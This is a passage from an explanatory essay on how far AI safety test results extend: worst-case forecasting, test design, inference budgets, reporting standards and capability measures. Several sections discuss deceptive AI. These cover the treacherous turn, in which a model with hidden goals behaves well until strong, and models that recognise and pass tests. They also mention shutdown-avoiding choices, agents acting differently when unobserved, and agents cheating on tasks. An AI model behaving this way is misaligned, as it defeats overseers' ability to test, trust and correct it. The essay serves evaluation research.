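The researchers tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all their settings. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous kind of error. The method's forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution. The method also worked fairly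 well for forecasting misaligned choices, such as avoiding a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions.

The forecasts covered increases of at most a thousandfold, and the new queries always came from the same source as the sample. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because a sample of 1,000 queries would have to predict a millionfold increase, and a billion real queries would probably include kinds that the sample lacked. Attackers also change their requests when the first ones fail.

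Other researchers have built on the approach. Angell and colleagues also use extreme value theory, to calculate the chance that at least one future query will exceed a chosen level of risk. In their experiment, the "deployment" set was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set, a much shorter extrapolation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that a small set of tasks gives a better forecast of their worst failure in use.

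### Good behavior while weak

The best-known reason to expect a new mechanism is the "treacherous turn", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014. In the definition quoted in *Scheming AIs* (2023), an AI system cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it begins without warning to pursue its own final goals.

A system might have goals its developers would reject. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that revealing those goals would be self-defeating while people can still retrain the system or shut it down. A system that understood this would behave well, but so would one with the intended goals, so developers couldn't tell the two apart from their good behavior. A trend toward better behavior wouldn't settle the question either, because a smarter system with unwanted goals would see more clearly why it should cooperate.

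Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden harmful goals, and they run 1,000 tests that it would pass whether or not it has them. If it passes them all, the chance is still 10% by Bayes' rule, because the results were equally likely in both cases.

*Scheming AIs* points out that a system can stop behaving well as it becomes more capable without having planned to. Suppose a system's only goal is to get high ratings from its users. While it is weak, honest help may be the best way to get them. If it later becomes able to manipulate people, manipulation may work better. Its good behavior would then end, even though its goal had not changed and it had never pretended to have a different one.

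*Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates the possible reasons for safety with a robber who doesn't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant, may be in jail, or may choose not to steal. Only the last reason would still apply to an adult robber who is free. Tests of a weak model often can't show whether it is trustworthy or merely unable to do harm, and that inability disappears as models improve. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a treacherous turn as an error placed where it does the most damage. A good average score is therefore poor protection against it.

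The argument limits what tests can show, but it doesn't make hidden goals likely. The 10% in the example was an assumption, and a critic who starts from 0.01% will also still be at 0.01% after the tests. The inference from good behavior still fails, because the critic's confidence must then come from something other than the tests.

A stronger reply is that a model would have to conceal its goals almost perfectly. If a model with hidden goals has a 1-in-1,000 chance of revealing them in each test, independently of the other tests, then 1,000 clean tests reduce a 10% probability of hidden goals to 3.9%, and 5,000 reduce it to below 0.1%. Early systems with bad goals would probably be clumsy at hiding them, so developers might catch some before any system became dangerous. The weakness of this reply is that it assumes the tests are independent, when a model that can recognize tests might pass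 all 5,000 because it recognizes them.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) disputes Bostrom's premise that an AI system could rapidly improve its own intelligence until it was far beyond human control. If ability grows slowly, people can study many systems of intermediate strength and correct their methods. Slow growth helps less if systems suddenly gain new opportunities to act, for example when a company gives an existing model access to its finances.

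There are few direct experiments. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one from a US research program on hidden faults in AI. A team built simple simulated environments that rewarded agents for behaving differently when unobserved. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not produce a treacherous turn, but the team could easily create similar behavior by corrupting the training data or having the agent imitate examples. The negative result is mild evidence that such behavior doesn't arise easily in simple agents. It provides little evidence about language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about deception and can reason about their own situation.

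The most useful response is to design tests in which the two kinds of system should behave differently, because adding many more tests in which both would behave well does almost nothing to distinguish them. Højmark and colleagues designed such a test by teaching models that their grader and their users wanted opposite things.

### What supports a step beyond the range

Knowing how a network works can support inferences about cases that nobody tested. For example, one network adds numbers by rotating around a circle, and the trigonometry explains why it gets sums right that were not in its training data. But the explanation covers only the checkpoint that was studied. When Varma and colleagues continued training similar networks on too little data, many lost the general solution, so a later checkpoint may not work the same way.

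A successful advance prediction can support a step beyond the tested range even when the mechanism is unclear. For example, Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimization held well beyond the sample counts they had used to choose it. Such a success is stronger evidence if the prediction could easily have been wrong. Predicting where a refusal rate will start to fall is therefore a more demanding test than predicting that it will stay at 100%, which many different theories would also predict. The size of the step also matters. If a method has correctly predicted the effects of a hundredfold increase several times, its prediction for another deserves some trust, but its prediction for a millionfold increase deserves much less.

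The safest basis for inferring safety outside the tested range is a bound, a limit that holds whatever the mechanism, provided its assumptions are true. If each of k attempts has at most a probability p of causing harm, the chance of any harm is at most k × p, even if the attempts influence one another. If p is one in a million and the system blocks all requests after the first 1,000, the total risk is at most 0.1%. It is difficult to establish p for every attempt, including those by an attacker who learns from earlier failures, and an average over test queries isn't enough. Similarly, results from a finite pool of answers can't show that best-of-N selection is safe at a larger N without an assumption about the reward model's largest errors.

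## How to test where a safety result stops holding

Testers can avoid much of this inference by covering the conditions in which people will use a system. Suppose a company wants to show that its assistant refuses dangerous requests at least 99% of the time. Its testers first list the resources that could change the result, such as context length, reasoning length and number of attempts. For each one, they test the full range the product allows, since an attacker can use all of it. If the assistant accepts 256,000 tokens, the tests have to go up to that length, even if a typical user sends 2,000.

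The testers then measure the refusal rate at values that grow by a constant multiple, such as 1,000, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 tokens. Five equally spaced values over the same range would include none between 1,000 and about 65,000, and could miss the start of a decline like Grok 4 Fast's, which began after 5,000 tokens of padding. For reasoning length, testers have to set the length themselves, because a model's default length also depends on how hard the question is for it.

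If the assistant refuses 99.9% of requests at 16,000 tokens and 97% at 64,000, the next test should be at 32,000. The one after that should be at about 23,000 if the refusal rate at 32,000 is below the threshold, or about 45,000 if it is above. This search finds one point where the rate crosses the threshold but can miss others, so the wide sweep has to come first.

### One long run or many separate runs

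AI agents work through a task in many steps, so testers can measure success at a range of token budgets without separate runs for each one. They let each run continue to the largest budget and record when the agent succeeded. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, warns in a July post on measuring ability that this is equivalent to separate runs only if agents don't adapt to the budget they expect. In METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other models, some scores jumped near the end of the budget because the models received a reminder to submit their work.

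A curve made this way can't fall if it counts a task as solved from the first correct answer onward. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used this rule at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. When they scored only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, results dropped on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Counting any correct answer makes sense for a dangerous ability if an attacker can recognize success, but a test of whether users get safe answers should score the answer they would receive.

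A curve of the best score so far can also rise because of lucky measurements. In another July post, METR (2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The curves for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 rose, but when METR remeasured the two models' final programs, it found no improvement over the starting point.

### When two resources rise together

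Varying one axis while keeping the others low can miss a failure that occurs only when two are high. In an invented example, a company claims that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of getting any harmful answer from its model. The model gives a harmful answer on 1 in 20,000 attempts with a short context and 1 in 2,000 with a long one.

| Context length | 1 attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
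| 2,000 tokens | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| 64,000 tokens | 0.05% | 4.9% |

If a tester starts with a short context and one attempt, then increases context length and the number of attempts separately, every test will pass. The claim fails when both are high. The long context makes each attempt ten times as risky, and 100 attempts make the total risk almost 100 times as high. These effects multiply, so adding the two separate increases to the starting risk gives 0.54%, which underestimates the combined risk.

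In *Deep Ignorance*, protections that helped against retraining or against dangerous information in the prompt failed when an attacker combined the two.

### Crossed designs and task difficulty

A crossed design tests every combination of the values chosen on each axis. McFadyen and colleagues crossed six models with five benchmarks and two feedback conditions, and ran each task five times, for about 24,000 runs in total. After each submission, the model received either feedback on whether its answer was correct or only confirmation that the answer had been saved, depending on the condition.

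A larger budget helped more with this feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 15.5 percentage points with feedback and 8.3 without. Testing different combinations of factors can also separate the effects of quantities that usually change together, which is why Wang paired the same models with different judges.

Testers should split results by task difficulty too. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a test of mostly short tasks will barely show the loss. Averages can also hide declines. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

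Testers should measure difficulty independently of the models under test. McFadyen and colleagues ranked tasks by how often their models solved them, which risks the same circularity as Wu and Lo's sorting of exam questions. The time a person needs to complete a task is a rough measure of difficulty, but it avoids this circularity.

### Predictions and thresholds fixed in advance

Testers can fit a trend to the results at smaller values and write down their predictions for the largest values before testing them. In the context-length example, they would use the results at the first three lengths to predict the refusal rates at 64,000 and 256,000 tokens. If the predictions are wrong, they have little reason to extend the trend beyond 256,000.

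Holding back part of the data at random guards against choosing a setting that suits only the prompts used to find it. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose a limit on the number of candidate answers, then measured the benefit on the other half. This provides no evidence about larger numbers of candidates.

Wang's study of judges shows why predictions need to be tested on new data. Wang compared ways to predict, before training, how badly a model would fool its judge. In the eight combinations used for the comparison, the best predictor correlated at 0.95 with the outcome, against 0.76 for the judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Wang then tested the prediction, unchanged, on three new judges. The result was inconclusive and did not favor the predictor that had looked best.

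Testers should also choose thresholds before they see results, and more than one if possible. Wang's main threshold turned out to be just above the level where the 7B judge usually settled, so small differences decided whether a run crossed it. At that threshold, the size of the model being trained seemed to matter with the 7B judge. Wang did not accept this effect, which disappeared at a lower threshold also chosen in advance.

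Testers should also choose their scoring rules before they see the results, because choosing a rule afterwards can let them choose the conclusion. METR estimates an agent's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. According to the technology news site eWeek (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had changed METR's estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

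### How many trials a claim needs

If a model fails at rate p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound after a clean test is the failure rate at which such a test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, so a plan that allows for one failure needs 473 trials to support a claim of "below 1%".

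A model's failure rate has to be well below the threshold for the model to pass such a test reliably. A model that fails 0.5% of the time meets the 1% threshold but has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and 300 variations on a few prompts are not independent trials.

A crossed design tests every combination of settings, so the number of trials grows quickly. Four settings on each of three axes give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and running 300 trials of each takes 19,200 trials. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average cost of about $10 for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, the whole design would cost about $192,000, although short tests of refusals are far cheaper.

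Running 300 trials in each of 64 cells, 19,200 in total, without a failure supports only 64 separate claims that a cell's failure rate is below 1%, each with a 5% risk of error. If the true failure rate were exactly 1% in every cell, about three cells would still show no failures by chance. For 95% confidence that all 64 rates are below 1%, each cell needs 712 trials without a failure, or about 45,600 in total.

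### Cheaper designs

Each of these designs for the same three axes saves trials by leaving something untested:

| Design | Trials | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One axis at a time (10 cells) | 3,000 | Failures that require two high values |
| Lowest and highest values only (8 cells) | 2,400 | Changes in between |
| Half of those eight cells | 1,200 | Which axis, or pair of axes, caused a change |
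| Only the cell expected to be worst | 300 | Failures anywhere else |
| 30 trials in all 64 cells, then more where failures appear | 1,920, plus the extra trials | Many failure rates of a few percent |

The half design might use high reasoning length only when context length and number of attempts are both low or both high. Testers then can't distinguish an effect of reasoning length from a joint effect of the other two. With 30 trials per cell, a model that fails 2% of the time has a 55% chance of showing no failures, so more than half of the cells with that failure rate would get no further testing.

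Testing only the most dangerous combination of settings requires the fewest tests, but testers have to know which combination that is. The highest value of a setting, such as context length, is not always the most dangerous. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could not complete even harmless tasks, so a test that counted completed harmful tasks only at that length would have made it look safe.

Another approach is to run a few trials in every cell and fit one statistical model to all the results, so each estimate draws on results from similar cells. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists one such method, HiBayES, which uses hierarchical Bayesian modeling. This works well if the failure rate changes smoothly. If one cell is much worse than its neighbors, the model will pull that cell's estimate toward theirs and may hide the failure.

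### How evaluators vary inference budgets

Evaluators have varied the inference budget, the limit on how much computation an agent can use per attempt, more thoroughly than any other factor. They have mostly measured ability, which matters for safety when the ability is dangerous.

| Test | Increase in token budget | Change in result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyberattack tasks, most capable models | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon rose from about 2 to 14 hours |
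| McFadyen and colleagues, FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | +11.7 points |
| McFadyen and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | +0.3 points |
| McFadyen and colleagues, HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | +0.3 points |
| METR, software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 million to 32 million | Time horizon barely changed |

AISI's horizons in the table are for 80% success, while METR's are for 50%. If a company set its limit for a dangerous cyber ability at a horizon of eight hours, the same models would be under it with the smaller budget and over it with the larger one. AISI also found that budget determined whether models could finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with less than 30 million tokens. The estimated trend in progress was also about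 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Extra computation has often made much less difference on software tasks. METR (2026) raised Opus 4.5's token budget in February because its score had not clearly leveled off, but the preliminary estimate hardly changed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a budget of 32 million tokens and gained only modestly beyond 5 million. Both are 2025 models, and AISI found that newer models generally gain more from extra computation, so a budget large enough for one generation may be too small for the next. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's routine, which includes six runs per task and a check that the token budget was sufficient.

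It is hard to tell when a curve has leveled off. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if the last doubling of the budget adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the success rate, which is equivalent to 1 point per tenfold increase. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, one success during the last doubling counts as weak growth, but two count as continued growth. On FrontierMath, where they had only 12 tasks, a single success during the last doubling makes the curve count as still rising. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would require evidence that a model has stopped reaching harder tasks.

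A safety result can also depend on how an agent spends its token budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested agents on budgets of 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving, but more slowly at large budgets. Eventually, starting separate attempts added more per token than continuing one attempt. A single long run may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with the same number of tokens.

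AISI and the security company Irregular suggest choosing a budget by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the budget is too small to solve anything, falls as successes appear, and rises again when extra tokens go to runs that won't succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for estimating what an attack normally costs, but it doesn't give an upper limit on ability, because a wealthy attacker may be willing to pay more. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens.

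Very large budgets also require harder tasks. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. MirrorCode tests whether agents can rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, but runs each task only three times.

Laboratories also vary attack budgets. The GPT-6 Astra system card plots resistance to jailbreaks against the number of attempts, and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help on any attempt. The attackers in this test could adapt to the model's replies and were quite different from those OpenAI had used in training. After publication, OpenAI added that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

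### Models that nobody has built yet

A sweep can't include a future model, and running a current model with more computation is a poor substitute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times more computation at inference to compensate. At that rate, matching a model with 100 times the training computation would take about 630 times more inference computation. The rate also varies, because larger models gain more from each token on long, difficult tasks.

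Ability can jump abruptly from one model to the next. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reported results on AISI's hardest simulated network attack. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so Sol's failures were not evidence that its successors would fail. Because AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, the results measure ability and don't show how the public versions would behave.

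Evaluators can use the trend across successive models to predict the next model's result before testing it. In November 2025, METR projected how the time horizons of OpenAI's models would grow over the following six months. Its pessimistic estimate was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it expected most reasonable versions of the calculation to stay below 20 hours, a level it considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. The projection assumed no major breakthrough or unusually large increase in computation. METR's tasks can't reliably test the 20-hour figure because it is above their 16-hour limit.

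The objection therefore defeats any claim that a sweep makes future models safe. It is weaker against using sweeps to decide whether to release a particular model, because testers can repeat the sweep once that model exists. But a model may cause harm inside the company before release. OpenAI now requires alignment tests before it uses Astra models internally, followed by a period of restricted use. These tests still come too late to prevent problems during training.

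## How to report the range a safety claim covers

Careful tests lose much of their value if a company publishes only that its model "refuses 99% of harmful requests". Readers can't tell which context lengths, reasoning settings or attack budgets the figure covers, or whether it still applies after the next update.

### What a complete statement contains

A published claim should state its property, threshold, tested range and fixed conditions. It should also include the metric, the behavior at the edges of the range, the uncertainty, and the changes that would require a new test.

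A safety claim should list its metric separately because two metrics for the same property can give conflicting results. For example, researchers have measured whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning both by removing the reasoning and by editing it, and the two methods showed opposite trends as model size increased.

Testers should list the values they used for compute, scale, search and context. If they kept one of these fixed, they should give its value and state that they didn't vary it. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether context length, for example, made no difference or the testers never checked.

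How results change near the edge of the tested range matters because two models that pass the same test can differ in how likely they are to fail beyond it. Suppose two models both refuse 99.5% of harmful requests at 64,000 tokens, the longest input tested. The first also refused 99.5% at every shorter length, while the second fell from 99.9% at 4,000 tokens to 99.8% at 16,000 and 99.5% at 64,000. Both meet a 99% threshold at every length tested, but the second is more likely to fall below it at 256,000.

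The changes that require a new test should be ones an outsider could recognize, such as new weights, a higher context limit, access to a new tool, or the release of a stronger open-weight model that attackers could use. "Any substantial change" is too vague because the company would decide what is substantial after making the change.

### The box-swap result in this form

The title of Xin's October 2026 paper on the box-swap task includes the claim "Larger Models Follow Their Steps More, Independent of Post-Training". The paper contains enough detail to write out the full version:

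| Item | Box-swap result |
|---|---|
| Property | A model's answer depends on its written steps |
| Metric | Share of problems in which the model carries an inserted wrong arrangement through to its answer |
| Threshold | None; the claim is that the share rises with model size |
| Tested range | Qwen3 from 0.6B to 14B, Gemma 3 from 1B to 12B, Llama 3 from 1B to 8B; 2 to 24 swaps |
| Fixed conditions | Four boxes, three worked examples, one edit per problem, most likely token always chosen, built-in reasoning off |
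| Lower edge | The smallest models often fail at the task itself |
| Upper edge | Qwen3 reaches 97–100% at 14B, so the metric has almost no room to rise |
| Uncertainty | 1,800 problems per model; for Llama 3 8B, a 95% interval of 70.4% to 74.5%; no repeated training runs |
| New test needed | A model can do four swaps without writing; built-in reasoning is on; the model is larger than 14B; the task is different |

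Ability at the task predicts the result better than size, which the headline gives as the cause. Across all 25 models and checkpoints, the share of edits a model followed correlated at 0.99 with the share of problems in which its own steps were correct up to the edit. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 4B were about equally good at the steps (93% and 94%) and both followed 85% of edits, although Gemma is more than twice as large. Some of that correlation is automatic, but size still mattered among the more capable models when Xin counted only problems they had solved correctly up to the edit.

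The claim "independent of post-training" also holds only for the larger models. On problems the models had solved correctly up to the edit, Qwen3 models with and without post-training differed by less than 3 percentage points at 4B parameters and above, but at 1.7B the figures were 86% with post-training and 58% without. Xin attributes this gap to a large difference in ability. The comparison also leaves out Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode, where a developer would most want to monitor reasoning.

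Xin also tried to vary training length, using saved checkpoints of OLMo 2, but none could do the task well enough to give a usable result. A complete report should list such an axis as tried without success, so that readers don't assume it had no effect.

A safety team would also need a threshold. If it required models to follow at least 90% of edits, the post-trained Qwen3 models would pass from 4B upward, Gemma 3 would pass only at 12B, and Llama 3 would not pass at any tested size. A headline that includes the main limits might read: "In three model families of up to 14B parameters, larger models depended more on their written steps in a box-tracking task, with built-in reasoning turned off."

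### Existing rules and practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Under that chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies should account in their risk assessments for the computing resources available when a model runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

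The Code also has rules on elicitation (getting a model to show the full extent of its abilities), which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes. Companies must use methods at least as good as the state of the art, and the methods must match both the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model. The examples include adjusting computation at the time of use, rate limits, tools and further training. These rules cover several important axes but don't set any values, so two companies could follow the same rule with token budgets that differ a hundredfold.

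According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code must have independent evaluators test their models unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Comparable benchmark scores are part of the evidence for similarity, but they support it only within the range the benchmarks cover. Two models with equal scores on short tasks may behave differently on long ones.

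*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help people misuse chemistry or biology. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The score measures how well a company describes its tests rather than how much of the range they cover, so a company that tested its model at a single token limit could still score well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, partly to find out which recommendations are hard for developers to follow.

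Some frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies on dangerous abilities, have included numerical triggers for new tests. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or after six months of improvements in post-training and elicitation. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their frameworks. Triggers like these can miss changes in how people use a finished model. In AISI's cyberattack tests, for example, a larger token budget let the same models do much longer tasks with no new training. The EU Code leaves the choice of triggers to companies, but its examples include inference compute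 and user access.

OpenAI has made a more specific commitment about written reasoning. Guan and colleagues promise to report monitorability results in future system cards for OpenAI's frontier reasoning models, "as long as" monitorability remains an important part of the company's safety strategy. This condition weakens the commitment, because OpenAI is most likely to stop relying on written reasoning if monitorability has fallen, which is when outsiders would most need the results. So far, OpenAI has kept reporting them, including the decline in GPT-6 Astra. It has also added results to the system cards of older models and published much of the test data, but some tests use private data, so outsiders can't repeat the whole set.

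Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that all leading developers report five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check relevant details of the model's architecture;
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4;
- how well the reasoning reflects the model's actual computation, using several kinds of test;
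- what share of harmful behavior the monitoring system misses;
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone.

In an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Davies and Bearman rated all three as fully reporting the benefit of reading the reasoning and only partly reporting the other four items. They conclude that reporting all five items is feasible because at least one company has reported each item. That conclusion is a little optimistic because most of the evidence is partial reporting.

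They leave the choice of tests to developers so that companies can adopt better methods and have no single benchmark to optimize for. But this also lets a developer report results at whichever reasoning length makes its model look best. That choice greatly affected the comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor. Requiring developers to plot results against reasoning length would fix this without prescribing the test.

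| Rule or proposal | Axes it covers | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Computation at use, rate limits, further training, attacker ability | Required values on each axis |
| STREAM | None required; it grades how well a report describes its tests | A minimum range |
| 2024 company triggers | Effective compute, time spent on post-training | Context length, number of attempts |
| OpenAI's monitorability results | Reasoning length | Context length |
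| Davies and Bearman | Before and after post-training; also compares task types and what the monitor can see | Reasoning length, context length |

Davies and Bearman also describe a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues for companies to report "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. This measure would be a useful new axis for describing the range of claims like the box-swap result, which depends on the models being unable to do four swaps without writing.

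### Two older models

Cryptographers have long made claims with explicit limits. In concrete security, a system is (t, q, ε)-secure if no attacker who runs for at most t steps and makes at most q queries succeeds with probability greater than ε. For tasks where guessing sometimes works, ε limits the attacker's advantage over guessing.

A block cipher, for example, encrypts data in blocks of n bits. With a given key, it never turns two different blocks into the same output, whereas truly random outputs would sometimes repeat. An attacker who sees q outputs can use this to tell the cipher from random outputs, with an advantage of at most

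q(q − 1) / 2^(n+1)

This assumes that the cipher has no other weakness. With 64-bit blocks, the limit is about 1 in 34 million after 2^20 blocks (8 megabytes), 0.2% after 2^28 (2 gigabytes) and 50% after 2^32 (34 gigabytes). The formula shows how the guarantee weakens with use, so users can change the key before the risk gets too high.

AI developers could use the same form, stating the number of attempts, the computing power and the highest acceptable success rate. The cryptographic limit covers every method within the budget, even those nobody has invented, as long as the assumption about the cipher is true. Tests of a language model cover only the attacks that testers tried, so an AI report can't honestly say "no attacker" and should name those attacks alongside the budget. AI developers also have no equivalent of changing the key, since a successful attack on a model usually works again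 until the developer retrains the model or adds a safeguard.

Automated vehicles provide a different model. Their operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to drive, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A car might be limited to driving below 40 miles per hour on mapped city streets when there is no snow. If a highly automated car leaves its domain and nobody takes over, it has to bring itself to a safe stop.

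An AI company can enforce the limits of a safety claim as well as publish them. If tests covered inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, the company can reject longer ones. It can also limit the number of attempts per user, or pause an agent that has run longer than the longest test.

Other limits are much harder to enforce. A car can detect snow, but a language model's operator may be unable to tell whether a user is a skilled attacker or a request is unlike anything in the tests. Attackers may also try to avoid detection, for example by splitting one long attack across many accounts. A company can't enforce any operating limits on an open-weight model that someone has downloaded.

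### How to measure capability

Context length and attempts have obvious units, but capability doesn't. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a common measure. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the actual tokens in a text probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its log-perplexity, or loss, is

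loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower loss means better prediction. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

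Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

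Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training, but objects to basing a limit on it. Loss is easy to game, and it misses much of what makes models capable because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. A cap on loss would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

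OpenAI's models support the objection about reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differed little in loss, despite being almost three years apart. Readers would therefore learn very little about the abilities covered by a safety claim "tested up to the loss of GPT-5.2".

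In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models follow the same pattern, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, particularly if a cap led companies to put more effort into post-training.

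Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because the companies split text into tokens differently. If two models each give the same passage a total negative log-probability of 80, but one divides it into 80 tokens and the other into 100, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but companies would still be using different test texts. Mowshowitz thinks the scores are still useful for following one company's models over time.

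Perplexity has remained informative while many benchmarks became too easy, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it could take effect early. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity.

The main alternative is an index such as Epoch AI's, described in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It places model ability and benchmark difficulty on one scale, so a model can get a score without taking every test. An index score includes the effects of post-training, but it may depend on the token budget and the choice of benchmarks.

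Safety reports can still include perplexity, even though Kaplan's objections to using it as the only limit are convincing. A report could give the loss after pre-training, an index score after post-training with its token budget, and the model's ability at the task in question. For the box-swap claim, ability at the task was the most informative of the three.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Testing every combination of resources is expensive, but testers can easily report what they have already done. They know their token limits and sampling settings, and can write "not varied" where that applies. Some testing also needs little hardware. Xin tested all 25 models on a single 16-gigabyte processor. Reputation may be a bigger obstacle than expense, because a company that lists its untested axes can look less careful than one that lists none. OpenAI attracted heavy scrutiny when it disclosed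 GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability. A shared format would reduce this risk by making every company's gaps visible.

Fuller reports can also create false precision. A statement that a model is safe "up to 64,000 tokens" may suggest a sharp boundary when that was only the longest context tested. Confidence intervals can mislead too. Xin's interval for the 14B post-trained Qwen3 model runs from 99.2% to 99.8%, but it covers only variation from the choice of problems, not from retraining the model. Reports should specify which kinds of variation an interval includes.

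Sometimes it is best to leave an entry blank and explain why. Guan and colleagues omit results from tests that add something to the prompt if fewer than 10% of the problems show the intended effect. This rule needs care, because a hint with no real effect on any problem will still seem to have one on about half of them by chance. The team therefore now checks for the effect on one set of samples and scores the monitor on another.

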